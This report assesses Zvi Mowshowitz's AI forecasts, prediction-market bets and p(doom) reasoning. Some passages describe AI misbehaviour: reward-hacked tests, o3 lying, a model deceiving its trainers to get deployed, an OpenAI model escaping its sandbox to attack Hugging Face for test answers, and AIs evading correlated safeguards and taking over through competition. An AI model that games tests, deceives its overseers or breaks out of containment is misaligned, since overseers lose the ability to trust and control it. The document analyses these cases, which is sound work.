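# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI forecasts since 2023 and how they turned out

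## How his forecasts can be scored, and how his prediction-market bets turned out

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, follows developments in artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has published a long weekly AI post, numbered from "AI #1", as well as separate essays. He played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, winning the 2001 Pro Tour in Tokyo and entering the game's Hall of Fame in 2007. He has a mathematics degree from Columbia University, has worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and for the gambling industry in Las Vegas, and ran MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose circle of writers and readers who like to attach probabilities to their opinions and bet on them, which makes it possible to check at least some of his predictions.

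### Markets, scores and verdicts

A prediction market trades shares that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a share pays 100 cents if a rocket reaches orbit this year and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% expects to profit by buying below 70 cents, and someone who thinks it is 40% expects to profit by selling above 40. Their trades move the price until few people see a reason to trade, and the price then serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Manifold, the site where Mowshowitz made the bets described below, explains its prices the same way. Its users trade mainly in play money called mana, written M. For scale, new users at one time got M1,000 for signing up. Mowshowitz also consults Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines its users' probability estimates, giving more weight to users with better records.

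Prediction markets tend to price very unlikely events too high. A trader who bets against a 4% long shot in January must lock up the money until December to earn about 4%, so few people bother. Mowshowitz knows this and often bets that such events won't happen. In 2023 he staked M100 against anyone using a nuclear weapon and earned M4.

Probability forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, while *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest Halfway Review* (2024), a post on the forecasting blog Entropic Thoughts, puts the best forecasters at about 0.1. A single score means little, because events correctly given a 70% chance still don't happen three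 times in ten. An average over many questions means more, especially when compared with another forecaster's average on the same questions.

Only some of Mowshowitz's predictions can be given a Brier score. One is his 10% chance that an AI would win a contest on the programming site Codeforces during 2024, which has both a probability and a date. Other predictions give a direction but no number, so they can only be marked right or wrong. For example, he guessed that version 6.0 of the image generator Midjourney would pass a test that earlier programs had failed. Much of his writing consists of judgments that no event could settle, such as his February 2023 statement that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft cared about the danger of AI killing everyone.

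From here on, this report uses four verdicts. A forecast is *right* if events went the way he said or the side he bet on won, and *wrong* if the opposite happened. It is *open* if its date has not come or its judge has not ruled. It *cannot be scored* if he did not say what would count against him, or if fair readers could interpret the wording as either right or wrong. When he gave a probability near 50%, the verdict matters little, and comparing his probability with the market price is more useful.

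Scoring remarks picked from Mowshowitz's newsletter would not give a fair hit rate. He writes a great deal, and most of his predictions are asides, so someone could make his record look good or bad by choosing which ones to quote. A fixed question set avoids this problem because someone else chooses the questions in advance and every answer counts. The yearly contest run with Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, provides such a set. For Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), Alexander posed fifty questions about the coming year and said he would settle them by his own judgment.

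### The 2023 bets

In mid-February 2023 Mowshowitz went through those questions on Manifold, decided whether to buy, sell or hold on each, and published his reasons. He reported the results himself. Of 42 settled markets in which he had traded, he won 30 and lost 12. His average win and average loss were both M185, for a net gain of M3,330 (18 × 185). He estimated that the opening prices implied he would win about 58% of the time, and he won 71%.

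A trader with no insight who had a 58% chance of winning each of 42 bets would expect 42 × 0.58 ≈ 24 wins, with a standard deviation of √(42 × 0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 3.2. Thirty wins is about 1.8 standard deviations above that, and luck alone would produce a result at least as good roughly one time in twenty. This assumes the questions were independent, but several concerned the war in Ukraine, and two depended on the same contest between Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis for the Republican nomination. Linked questions make unusually high or low totals more common, so the chance of doing this well by luck was somewhat higher than one in twenty.

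Bets on four subjects unrelated to AI brought in about M2,500, three-quarters of his net gain. He made M941 on China's official COVID count, M553 betting against DeSantis, M539 on a cryptocurrency question and M465 betting for Trump.

Mowshowitz raised some of the objections himself. In a footnote to *2024 ACX Predictions* (2024), he explains that the totals include all his later trades, which he calls an unfair advantage because he could return to a market months later and add to a position when the price had not kept up with the news. On the COVID question, he raised his investment from M200 to M400. He also suspected that he had been lucky in a year when little happened outside AI, since people who bet against dramatic events do well in quiet years.

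The quiet year only partly explains his results. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that the contest's entrants were most surprised by Bitcoin finishing above $30,000, SpaceX's Starship failing to reach orbit, inflation falling so fast, and President Biden's approval staying so low. Mowshowitz had bet correctly on three of these but lost M430 on inflation, his largest loss of the year.

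A better reason for caution is that some of Mowshowitz's edge came from Metaculus, which forecast more accurately than Manifold. Astral Codex Ten found that Manifold's prices would have placed in the 89th percentile of contestants. That is a good result for one person but a poor one for a crowd, since the median guess of 150 random entrants did better. Metaculus reached the 99.5th percentile. Mowshowitz could see both sites' numbers when he bet, and several of his winning trades just moved Manifold's price toward Metaculus's. For example, he won M285 by betting against an evacuation around a Ukrainian nuclear plant when Manifold stood at 40% and Metaculus at 20%.

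In his notes on individual trades, he judges the decision separately from the result. He won M179 betting that Vladimir Putin would keep power but thought the bet mediocre because better odds came along later. He won M24 on Finland's path into NATO but called his logic bad because he had never asked whether Finland would join without Sweden. He was plainly wrong to expect Twitter's revenue to rise, and lost only M10 because he noticed in time and hedged cheaply. He lost M182 on a question about an augmented-reality headset after overlooking a product that counted. He wrote that a surprisingly large share of his big losses came from misreading the question or missing something dumb. He conceded less on inflation, where he had doubled down. He maintained afterward that the market's 27% had been far too low and that the country had been lucky.

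### The AI questions of 2023

Five of the settled questions concerned AI. He won three and lost two, for a net gain of M104.

The first win, M58, came from the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, was misbehaving in public that February, and he bought M500 of YES because he thought neither company would let such trouble delay a product. GPT-4 came out in March. He later wrote that the price should have been above 95% from the start. Some people trading on the release may have known more than he did. The LessWrong forum post *Chat GPT-4 is already here!! Who could have seen that coming…* describes meeting traders at San Francisco gatherings who said they had inside information, one of whom lost money anyway.

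He staked more, M1,000, on someone producing an AI that could generate videos at least ten seconds long, and put the chance in the low 90s. He found the video generators of 2023 disappointing and close to useless, but the question didn't require good videos, and he won M200. He also won M73 by betting that self-driving cars would not be allowed into heavy rush-hour traffic that year.

His losses came from errors in opposite directions. On whether an AI would win a programming competition, he thought recent progress and new funding made the chance at least 50%, and he bought YES up to 42%. There was no sign that any AI had won, so he lost M74 and wrote that he had been clearly wrong. On whether a deepfake, a convincing fake made with AI, would do real damage and make the news, he put the chance at 35%, bet against it and lost M153. That forecast counts as *wrong*, but the verdict is weak.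 The price stayed around 90% until the end because traders were unsure what would count, and Mowshowitz said afterward that he still didn't know which case had settled the question or who had been harmed.

A sixth AI question was still unsettled when he reviewed the year. In June 2022 Alexander had bet that within three years an image generator would be able to follow complicated descriptions. A program got ten attempts at each of five prompts and passed if it drew at least three of the five scenes correctly in every detail. One prompt asked for a library scene in the style of stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander claimed victory that September with pictures from Google's Imagen, but Edwin Chen of the data company Surge AI disagreed. The contest question, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*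 (2022), therefore depended on whether Chen was satisfied.

Mowshowitz read Chen's objections, saw that Chen's standard was far stricter than Alexander's, and bought M270 of NO with the market at around 71%. By the end of the year, he had tried the prompts on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, got one clear success and one arguable one, and guessed that Midjourney 6.0 would pass. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, ruled on January 8 that both programs fell short. Metaculus resolved its question as No, although its forecasters had put Yes at 90%, so Mowshowitz's original bet was right and his later guess was wrong. Alexander eventually won his own bet. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) credits ChatGPT 4o with passing the test in June 2025, just as the three years ran out.

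### Guessing blind in 2024

Mowshowitz took the 2023 result as a sign that he had deferred to the market too much. For 2024 he added the step of first writing down a probability for each question without looking at any prediction market, though he allowed himself facts and financial prices. Then he looked at Manifold and usually traded to move the price a little toward his own probability. Finally he entered a forecast on Metaculus that took both his own probability and Manifold's into account. He wrote that anyone comparing him with other forecasters should use the Metaculus number.

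Three of the questions he answered concerned AI. One was whether an AI would win on Codeforces, which he doubted because the best programmers are so far above merely good ones. AI had reached about the 85th percentile, and he thought it would need more than a year to cover the remaining distance. A year earlier he had given AI even odds of winning a programming competition, so he had evidently learned from the M74. Another question concerned Q*, an OpenAI research project that had leaked to the press in late 2023. The third concerned Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. His future was in doubt after the board crisis of November 2023.

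| Question for 2024 | Blind | Manifold | Traded to | Metaculus entry | Outcome | Brier, blind | Brier, Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a Codeforces contest | 10% | 16% | 14% | 10% | No | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| OpenAI publishes information describing Q* | 35% | 26% | 27% | 26% | No | 0.123 | 0.068 |
| Sutskever still leads Superalignment at year's end | 60% | 60% | 60% | not stated | No | 0.360 | 0.360 |

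The averages are 0.164 for his blind numbers and 0.151 for Manifold, a difference too small to be meaningful over three questions. Sutskever left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Mowshowitz had supposed that Sutskever would stay, since Sutskever expected powerful AI soon and saw OpenAI as the place that mattered. The Q* question resolves to No only on a strict reading. OpenAI never described a project by that name, but in September 2024 it released o1, a model trained to reason at length, which press reports had connected with Q*. Counting o1 as a Yes would change the scores to 0.42 for Mowshowitz and 0.55 for Manifold.

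The rest of the set is more revealing, because on several questions he and the market were far apart. Leaving out one question that the contest later dropped, his blind number differed from Manifold's price by 20 points or more on eight. He was nearer the truth on one of them, Trump's felony conviction before the election, which he put at 60% against the market's 35%. Manifold was nearer on the other seven:

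- the removal of cannabis from the strictest US drug schedule (he said 80%, the market stood at 34%; it didn't happen)
- Benjamin Netanyahu remaining Israel's prime minister all year (25% against 53%; he remained)
- electric vehicles passing 11% of US sales (85% against 59%; they didn't)
- a presidential elector breaking a pledge (50% against 27%; none did)
- Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket reaching space (65% against 45%; it first flew in January 2025)
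- Bitcoin rising over the year (40% against 65%; it rose)
- the Shanghai stock index rising (44% against 67%; it rose)

Over the eight questions, his blind Brier score averages 0.43 and Manifold's 0.20, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecasts he entered on Metaculus after seeing the market average 0.31, so he moved in the right direction but not far enough. Eight questions are few, and he might have done better in a different year. Still, any edge over the market would have to show up where he disagreed with it, and these results make the caution he had blamed himself for in 2023 look wiser.

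The dropped question would have made his results worse. A few minutes after first hearing of NASA's Artemis II mission, he gave an 85% chance that it would take a crew near the moon in 2024. When he saw that Manifold's estimate was 17%, he cut his to 22% and wrote that he had used the wrong comparison, because the delays he had looked up happened to missions much closer to launch. Metaculus removed the question within days, when NASA gave up on a 2024 flight.

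Two other comparisons point the same way, but less strongly. Halfway through 2024, the blog Entropic Thoughts estimated how the blind forecasts would score if the crowd's latest probabilities were accurate. Mowshowitz scored 0.183, the blog's own author 0.176 and the crowd's forecasts from the start of the year 0.167 (lower is better). Mowshowitz was therefore slightly behind a strong forecaster at midyear, since the blog's author finished with 0.21 and placed 138th among 2,087 entrants, according to Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*. On 19 questions about 2021 that Mowshowitz, Alexander and a market had all priced, Mowshowitz averaged 0.16, Alexander 0.20 and the market 0.14. Mowshowitz is a better forecaster than most people who try it, but the market tends to beat him when he works without seeing its number.

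### The Hard Fork questions

In the same post, Mowshowitz estimated the probability of a set of predictions from Hard Fork, a technology podcast hosted by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. He found the list on Manifold, so he could not make his estimates without first seeing the market's odds. On whether Google would catch up with OpenAI, he began by selling a little at 36%. He then reversed the trade and put the chance at about 45%, because Google's chatbot Bard was improving, ChatGPT seemed to be getting worse in some ways, and he was tempted to switch.

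Manifold's *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality* required that by the end of 2024 Google have a model roughly equal to OpenAI's best and products that had cut into ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market. Roose settled it as No because only the first had happened. An experimental version of Google's Gemini led Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, but he saw no appreciable change in market share. Some traders protested, citing Gemini's fifty million downloads on Android. Mowshowitz's bet was *wrong*, with a Brier score of 0.20 against the market's 0.13, though his hunch about the models was sound.

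Several of the others show how much depends on wording. He put about 90% on Google's search results getting worse because Google could not detect AI-written text, but this cannot be scored because nobody had said how to measure it. He refused to give a probability for a claim about social media making it harder to see which stories resonate with voters, because he found its meaning unclear. He did well on two forecasts with firmer wording. He bet heavily against Meta's social network Threads overtaking Twitter in daily users, including an order for M10,000 at 15%, and it didn't overtake Twitter. He also bought, at a little over 70%, the prediction that Meta would drop its chatbots modeled on celebrities, which it did that summer. He was wrong about TikTok. He raised the market's 84% chance of the app getting through the presidential term unscathed to about 90%, reasoning that no one would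 move against it in an election year. In April 2024 Biden signed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban.

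## His estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe, and his reasons

Since 2023 Mowshowitz has put his p(doom), the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a comparably bad outcome, at 60% to 70%. That is high even among people who work on AI risk. In a list of such estimates kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, his is lower than that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known AI pessimists, and higher than that of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who went on to head safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

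### The number since 2023

Published lists give his 2023 figure as 60%, citing an interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee that August. By spring 2025 he had raised it, saying in *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode of Nathan Labenz's podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that it "has gone up to 0.7". As odds, 60% is 3 to 2 and 70% is 7 to 3, so he was treating the news of those two years as about one and a half times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

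His own arguments would have led him to an estimate higher than 0.7, but he said he lowered it because he had doubts about his model and other people were more optimistic. He could adjust his 2024 contest forecasts toward market prices, but there is no useful market price for human extinction because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

When Labenz brought up the 70% again in September 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, Mowshowitz said the news since had raised it more than lowered it, though not to 80%. He now expected AGI somewhat later, which lowered his estimate, but he thought American energy policy, looser controls on chip exports and new evidence about reinforcement learning raised it by more. He added that such estimates should be given to one significant figure. Early in 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!*,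 he said the latest changes roughly cancelled out and gave his number as "seventy ish". He allowed an exception to the one-digit rule for numbers that start with a nine or a zero, presumably because rounding would turn 1% into 0%. In August 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he was still using a figure of about 70%.

His reasons changed more than his estimate did. In spring 2025 his best reason for hope, apart from the chance that he was wrong, was that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might take a long time to arrive. A year later he thought development was going too fast, and he had shifted much of his hope to the way Anthropic trains its model Claude. The new reason for hope may have roughly offset the weakening of the old one, but outsiders can't check this, and rounding to one digit hides any change between 65% and 75%.

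He did not attach a date to the number or define doom in any of these exchanges. In most of the scenarios he describes, humans die because AIs have taken the resources humans need to live. He also talks about people losing power over their future, but doesn't say whether a comfortable life under AI rule would count as doom. PauseAI notes that people often give p(doom) without a time horizon, which makes the figures hard to compare. His one-digit rule reflects how rough his judgment is, but it doesn't solve that problem. A 70% chance of catastrophe by 2035 is a different forecast from a 70% chance of it ever happening, and his number could mean either.

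His p(doom) cannot be scored. Giving a date for the catastrophe would help only a little, because there is just one outcome to check and, if it happened, no one would survive to record it. His reasons are easier to test, since several of them concern AI systems that already exist.

### Reinforcement learning and misbehavior

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well. If the grading doesn't distinguish real success from a convincing fake, both earn the same reward, and training strengthens whichever the model finds more easily. Mowshowitz's usual example is a model that is asked to write code that passes a test and instead makes the code report success.

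In spring 2025 he pointed to o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model, which made things up and then defended them. OpenAI had reported that o3 hallucinated twice as much as its predecessor. He concluded that models get less aligned (less inclined to do what people want) the more reinforcement learning they receive. That September he said that developers were using more and more of it, so models would become less aligned in the next phase unless someone did something about it.

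The evidence since then has been mixed. In an August 2026 interview, he said he trusted factual statements from the leading models more than those from an ordinary person, and that over several years readers had caught AI errors in his posts only a few times. The lying he had complained about in o3 had become a much smaller problem. But shortly before the interview, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get the answers. Mowshowitz called this the classic failure that people on the LessWrong forum were describing in 2008, because the model pursued its assigned goal in a way nobody could have wanted. When Labenz asked how he could know the model understood that nobody wanted this, Mowshowitz narrowed his claim, saying that the model would have answered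 correctly if asked but had never considered the question.

The attack supports his expectation of worse behavior better than it supports his explanation, since he said himself that outsiders could not tell whether simple mistakes or something more fundamental had caused it. Claude had misbehaved too, and Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written constitution, a statement of the values and character it should have. At one point in the August interview he took Claude's misbehavior as a poor result for constitutional training, and at another he blamed the reinforcement learning that Anthropic mixes in. Both could be partly true, but then Claude's behavior is weak evidence for either. His September 2025 prediction cannot be scored, because he named no measure of alignment and made an exception in case anyone tried to fix the problem.

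### Why he expects safeguards to fail together

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, hopes that many imperfect defenses together may be enough. Labenz put this view to Mowshowitz in September 2025 and has since argued for something similar in The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*. If five safeguards each catch 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only one dangerous action in 100,000 gets past all five. But if all five miss the same actions, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single safeguard.

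Mowshowitz expects something close to the second case once AI is capable enough. He thinks a system that can predict how its checkers will respond will misbehave only when it expects to succeed, and will look well behaved until then. He expects the abilities to hide plans, disguise reasoning and persuade supervisors to arrive at roughly the same time, because all of them depend on modeling other minds. Adding more AIs as supervisors doesn't reassure him if they would also like to be rid of people. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* (2024), he described a small example. A model worked out that its trainer was testing whether it would say the Moon landing was fake to get deployed. It told the truth to hide its willingness to deceive, so a trainer grading only the answer would have passed it.

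Mowshowitz concedes that layers of defense gain time, and that a short delay might be long enough to find a better solution. This leaves much of Karnofsky's hope intact, because neither man can say how long the delay would be. Several protections failed together in the Hugging Face attack, but mostly through carelessness, so the attack doesn't settle the question. OpenAI had lowered the model's safeguards, the sandbox had a route to the internet, and nobody looked for a week. Mowshowitz said he had not expected the open internet connection.

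His theory is also hard to test before it is too late. Whether he or Karnofsky is right, defenses will keep catching clumsy misbehavior for now, but if Mowshowitz is right, they will eventually stop working. Mowshowitz compares people who are reassured by the record so far to someone in February 2020 who doubted the COVID warnings because nobody they knew was ill. But anyone who looked at case counts then could see them rising. His best equivalent is the growing list of models caught cheating, and the safeguards or the public did notice those failures.

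### Obedient AIs and the 5% floor

Mowshowitz thinks people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. In his scenario, everyone has an AI agent more capable than they are. An agent that has to wait for its owner's approval gets less done, so owners who stop checking their agents' decisions do better. The agents told to gather resources as aggressively as they can end up with most of them, including the computing power to run more agents. Some people would also free their AIs on purpose. He guesses, without giving a source, that about 10% of people in tech want AI to take over. Eventually, humans can't afford what they need to survive.

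Mowshowitz doubts that people would keep ownership of the companies and the land for long. A share certificate is an entry in a database, and he thinks history shows that people who lose all real power tend to lose their property too. He accepts that laws and governments keep competition among humans within bounds, but he thinks this works partly because each person is in one place, lives a few decades and eventually has enough. AI agents would not share those limits. This is the least tested part of his case, since no economy has yet included such agents.

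Mowshowitz relied on it in August 2026 to answer David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who works on the Safeguarded AI program at the British research agency ARIA. According to Labenz, Davidad's p(doom) had fallen from around 70% to under 5%. Davidad thinks constitutional training makes models good, and he expects customers to push companies toward it. He blames models' bad behavior on reinforcement learning from automatically checkable answers.

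Mowshowitz replied that a 95% chance of alignment does not make p(doom) 5%. It only stops p(doom) from going lower. Let *c* be the chance that humans lose out through competition even though the AIs are aligned. Then:

p(doom) = 0.05 + 0.95 × *c*

If *c* is zero, the formula gives 5%. If *c* is 20%, it gives 24%, and if *c* is 50%, about 53%. To get back to 70%, *c* has to be about 68%. The formula assumes that every failure of alignment is fatal. If only half were, the minimum would be 2.5%.

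The arithmetic is right, and it shows that the two men need to argue about *c*, which must be close to zero for Davidad's estimate to hold. Mowshowitz said that if AIs did exactly what each user wanted, and freely downloadable superintelligences were as good as private ones, he would put the chance of catastrophe at no less than 70%. In that scenario nearly all of his estimate comes from competition, so evidence about models lying or cheating would hardly change it.

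He also doubted the 95%. He finds constitutional training more promising than the alternatives and places much of his hope in it, but he doesn't think it works that reliably, or that companies will adopt it just because it is better. He gave two examples of customers putting up with misalignment. Fans still demand the return of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered its users, and people kept using o3 even though it lied, because it reasoned better than its rivals. But he admitted that he and others dropped o3 sooner because it lied, and that reliability helped Anthropic succeed. This supports a weaker version of Davidad's point about the market, that customers punish misalignment but tolerate a lot of it in the most capable model.

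### Who would be in charge

One way to reduce the competition Mowshowitz fears is to have a single dominant AI, or a small group controlling the strongest ones. Nobody would then have to keep up with a more ruthless rival, so society could tolerate some inefficiency and reserve certain decisions for humans. But the people in control would hold enormous power, and they might seize more or use it badly. Spreading the power out avoids this, but then nobody can stop the competition.

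He says all of the options sound terrifying. He thinks many people reject concentrated power because they understand it from history, then hope superintelligence won't be real enough to cause the other problem. In 2025 he described a narrow path on which humans keep some collective ability to steer, perhaps with AI helping to design better institutions, but he offered no design of his own. His argument is a useful reply to anyone who considers only one of the two dangers, but it doesn't show that the path is narrow. Republics already divide power without giving up the ability to govern, and he agrees that they work at today's level of technology.

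He wants more time because he has no solution. He would support actively slowing the leading labs if AI were about to take over most AI research, or if people were about to misuse it for biological attacks or cyberattacks that defenders couldn't prepare for. He thinks little would be lost from a modest delay. If someone in 2020 had agreed to use only models three months behind the best in return for much less risk, they would have given up very little. The delay would matter a great deal only if AI were improving extremely fast, and in that case the worry about speed would be justified.

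Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, is far more hopeful than Mowshowitz. The day before the August interview, Ball wrote that "with even moderate prudence, things will probably go extraordinarily well". Mowshowitz answered that good odds require much more than moderate prudence, and that companies and governments aren't managing even that much. The week when nobody watched the sandbox is good evidence for his second claim. But a company's carelessness doesn't show that moderate care would have been too little, so it doesn't refute Ball's prediction. The two are closer on policy, since Ball also signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter in favor of a temporary slowdown.

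Mowshowitz's remedy needs rival companies, and eventually rival countries, to hold back together. He had just found the same weakness in Davidad's plan, which he dismissed partly because people never "just" do the sensible thing. To change what developers stand to lose, he would make them strictly liable when their AI does something that would be a crime for a person, and let the labs make safety agreements without fear of antitrust law. He has long been more willing than most pessimists to try for cooperation. In 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he said that one of the biggest barriers to coordination was people assuming it couldn't be done.

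### A biological incident by August 2027

Mowshowitz set a deadline for one of his forecasts about catastrophic risk. On August 4, 2026, he put the chance of a really serious viral incident within the next twelve months at roughly 5%. He was thinking mainly of terrorists or a hostile state using AI to make a pathogen, and he thought the first such incident had some chance of becoming a pandemic. He did not say how many illnesses or deaths would count as serious, or how to establish that AI had helped.

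He worries about biology partly because he expects little warning before an outbreak. Hackers start with easy targets and work up, so the public sees the danger grow, but a new pathogen either spreads well enough to start an outbreak or it doesn't. He therefore defends Anthropic's very broad filters on biology questions, even if more than 99% of the requests they block are legitimate. He argues that researchers who have to use models six months behind the best ones lose at most six months of progress.

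The forecast is *open* until August 2027, and a year without an incident would be only weak evidence about its accuracy. If nothing happens, his 5% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.0025, while a 0.5% forecast would have scored 0.000025, and both are nearly perfect. He raised this difficulty, asking whether a 5% chance would look any different from a 0.5% chance. Even if the true risk were 5% every year, the chance of ten years without an incident would be about 60%.

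## His forecasts of AI capabilities, timelines and economic effects

In 2025 Mowshowitz lengthened his timelines, his probabilities for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and in 2026 he shortened them again. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. He explained the direction of each change more fully than its size, which limits how much of these forecasts anyone can score.

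### Longer timelines in 2025

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, from September 2025, he said the chance of AGI arriving that year had fallen at least tenfold in four months. He said the chances for 2026 and 2027 had also dropped a good deal, but the chance for 2030 had barely changed. He did not give the earlier figures.

Labenz found this puzzling. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August, and it could finish slightly longer software tasks than expected from the trend in earlier models. Models had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another OpenAI model had come second in an elite programming contest, a year and a half after Mowshowitz doubted that AI could catch the best programmers within a year. Mowshowitz replied that none of this was much of a surprise by then. He said very short timelines had depended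 on surprises, such as a jump far above the trend or a new method as important as reasoning models, and without one there were fewer ways for AGI to arrive soon.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose AGI needs one more breakthrough, which has a 10% chance of happening in each half-year, and AGI follows six months after it.

| AGI by the end of | Chance at the start of 2025 | Chance after six months with no breakthrough |
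|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 0% |
| 2026 | 27% | 19% |
| 2027 | 41% | 34% |
| 2030 | 69% | 65% |

The pattern matches the one he described, even if everything else improves on schedule. If the quiet months were also evidence that the chance of a breakthrough is below 10%, the probabilities for later dates would fall further. But a large drop for 2025 takes no special insight, because anyone would lower their odds on an unlikely event as the deadline approaches. AGI did not arrive in 2025, so he was right about that year, as nearly everyone was. His changes for 2026 and 2027 cannot be scored without his starting probabilities.

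He made a firmer forecast based on the name GPT-5. He reasoned that OpenAI would not have used the name on this model if it had been close to releasing something much stronger, so people could basically rule out a GPT-6-sized jump from the company in 2025. He was right. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 that year, and GPT-6 in 2026.

He also warned against reading too much into GPT-5's poor reception. OpenAI had hyped it, then botched the launch by sending many users to its smaller versions. When he compared GPT-5 with the original GPT-4 instead of the models of a few months earlier, he thought it was a large advance, perhaps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought it was a mistake to conclude from the reception that AGI was many years away, and the events of 2026 support his view.

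The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also lengthened its timelines over the same year. In April 2025 it had published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario would take about eighteen months. In mid-2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group calculated that the scenario's rapid final advance to superintelligence would fall between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

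This is compatible with Mowshowitz calling 2025 "on trend", because he was comparing new models with the trend of earlier ones, while the AI Futures Project was comparing them with a faster scenario. The group's best guess, which it was very unsure about, was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run since GPT-4.5 in February 2025. That fits Mowshowitz's reading of GPT-5.

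### The Math Olympiad argument

The Olympiad sets high-school students six problems over two days, each worth seven points. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google each solved the first five problems and got nothing on the sixth, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. Mowshowitz pointed out that problems three and six are normally the very hard ones, but problem three was easier that year. Probably no model would have won gold if problem three had been harder or the threshold one point higher.

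He also thought the Olympiad was a poor guide to research. Contestants know where to look because every problem has a solution they can find in a few hours with school methods, whereas mathematicians working on an open problem have no such assurance. As a student, he qualified for the US round below the Olympiad, and he believes he scored zero in that round.

Labenz objected that the models had written proofs, which are harder to grade than numerical answers, and that this suggested training on easily checked problems was carrying over to reasoning in general. Mowshowitz answered that checking a proof is still much easier than finding one. He used to practice with future members of the US team, and he could usually follow their proofs of problems he had failed to solve. He concluded that the gold medals should astonish a visitor from 2020, but that people who had kept up with AI could basically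 shrug.

Soon afterward, AI solved well-known open problems in research mathematics. Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving one such problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

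The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran the whole proof through four separate checks, one using independently written software, and found no errors.

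Mowshowitz had the facts about the Olympiad right, and he did not claim that research mathematics was far off. But his advice to shrug now looks wrong, since the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved only sixteen months after that contest for teenagers. His related remark about the programming contest also looks wrong. He noted that OpenAI's model found a good solution almost at once and then failed to build on it, and he expected it to do worse in a longer contest. Alpöge's chronology of the steps leading to the Riemann proof covers six weeks, and he says Claude pulled far ahead of him toward the end.

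Labenz's interpretation has held up better, though the Riemann proof supports only part of it. A computer can check a Lean proof completely, so the result shows how good AI has become at work that a machine can grade. It is weaker evidence of AI's ability at work that is hard to grade, the kind Labenz had in mind.

Few forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. The Metaculus forecast was around 2035, and as recently as July it was in the 2040s. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz acknowledges that many users don't update their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

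### Shorter timelines in 2026

He had already changed his own timelines by then. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, had published a report on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and several prominent forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 18, 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the changes. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027, meaning one able to take over AI research, at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slowed development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

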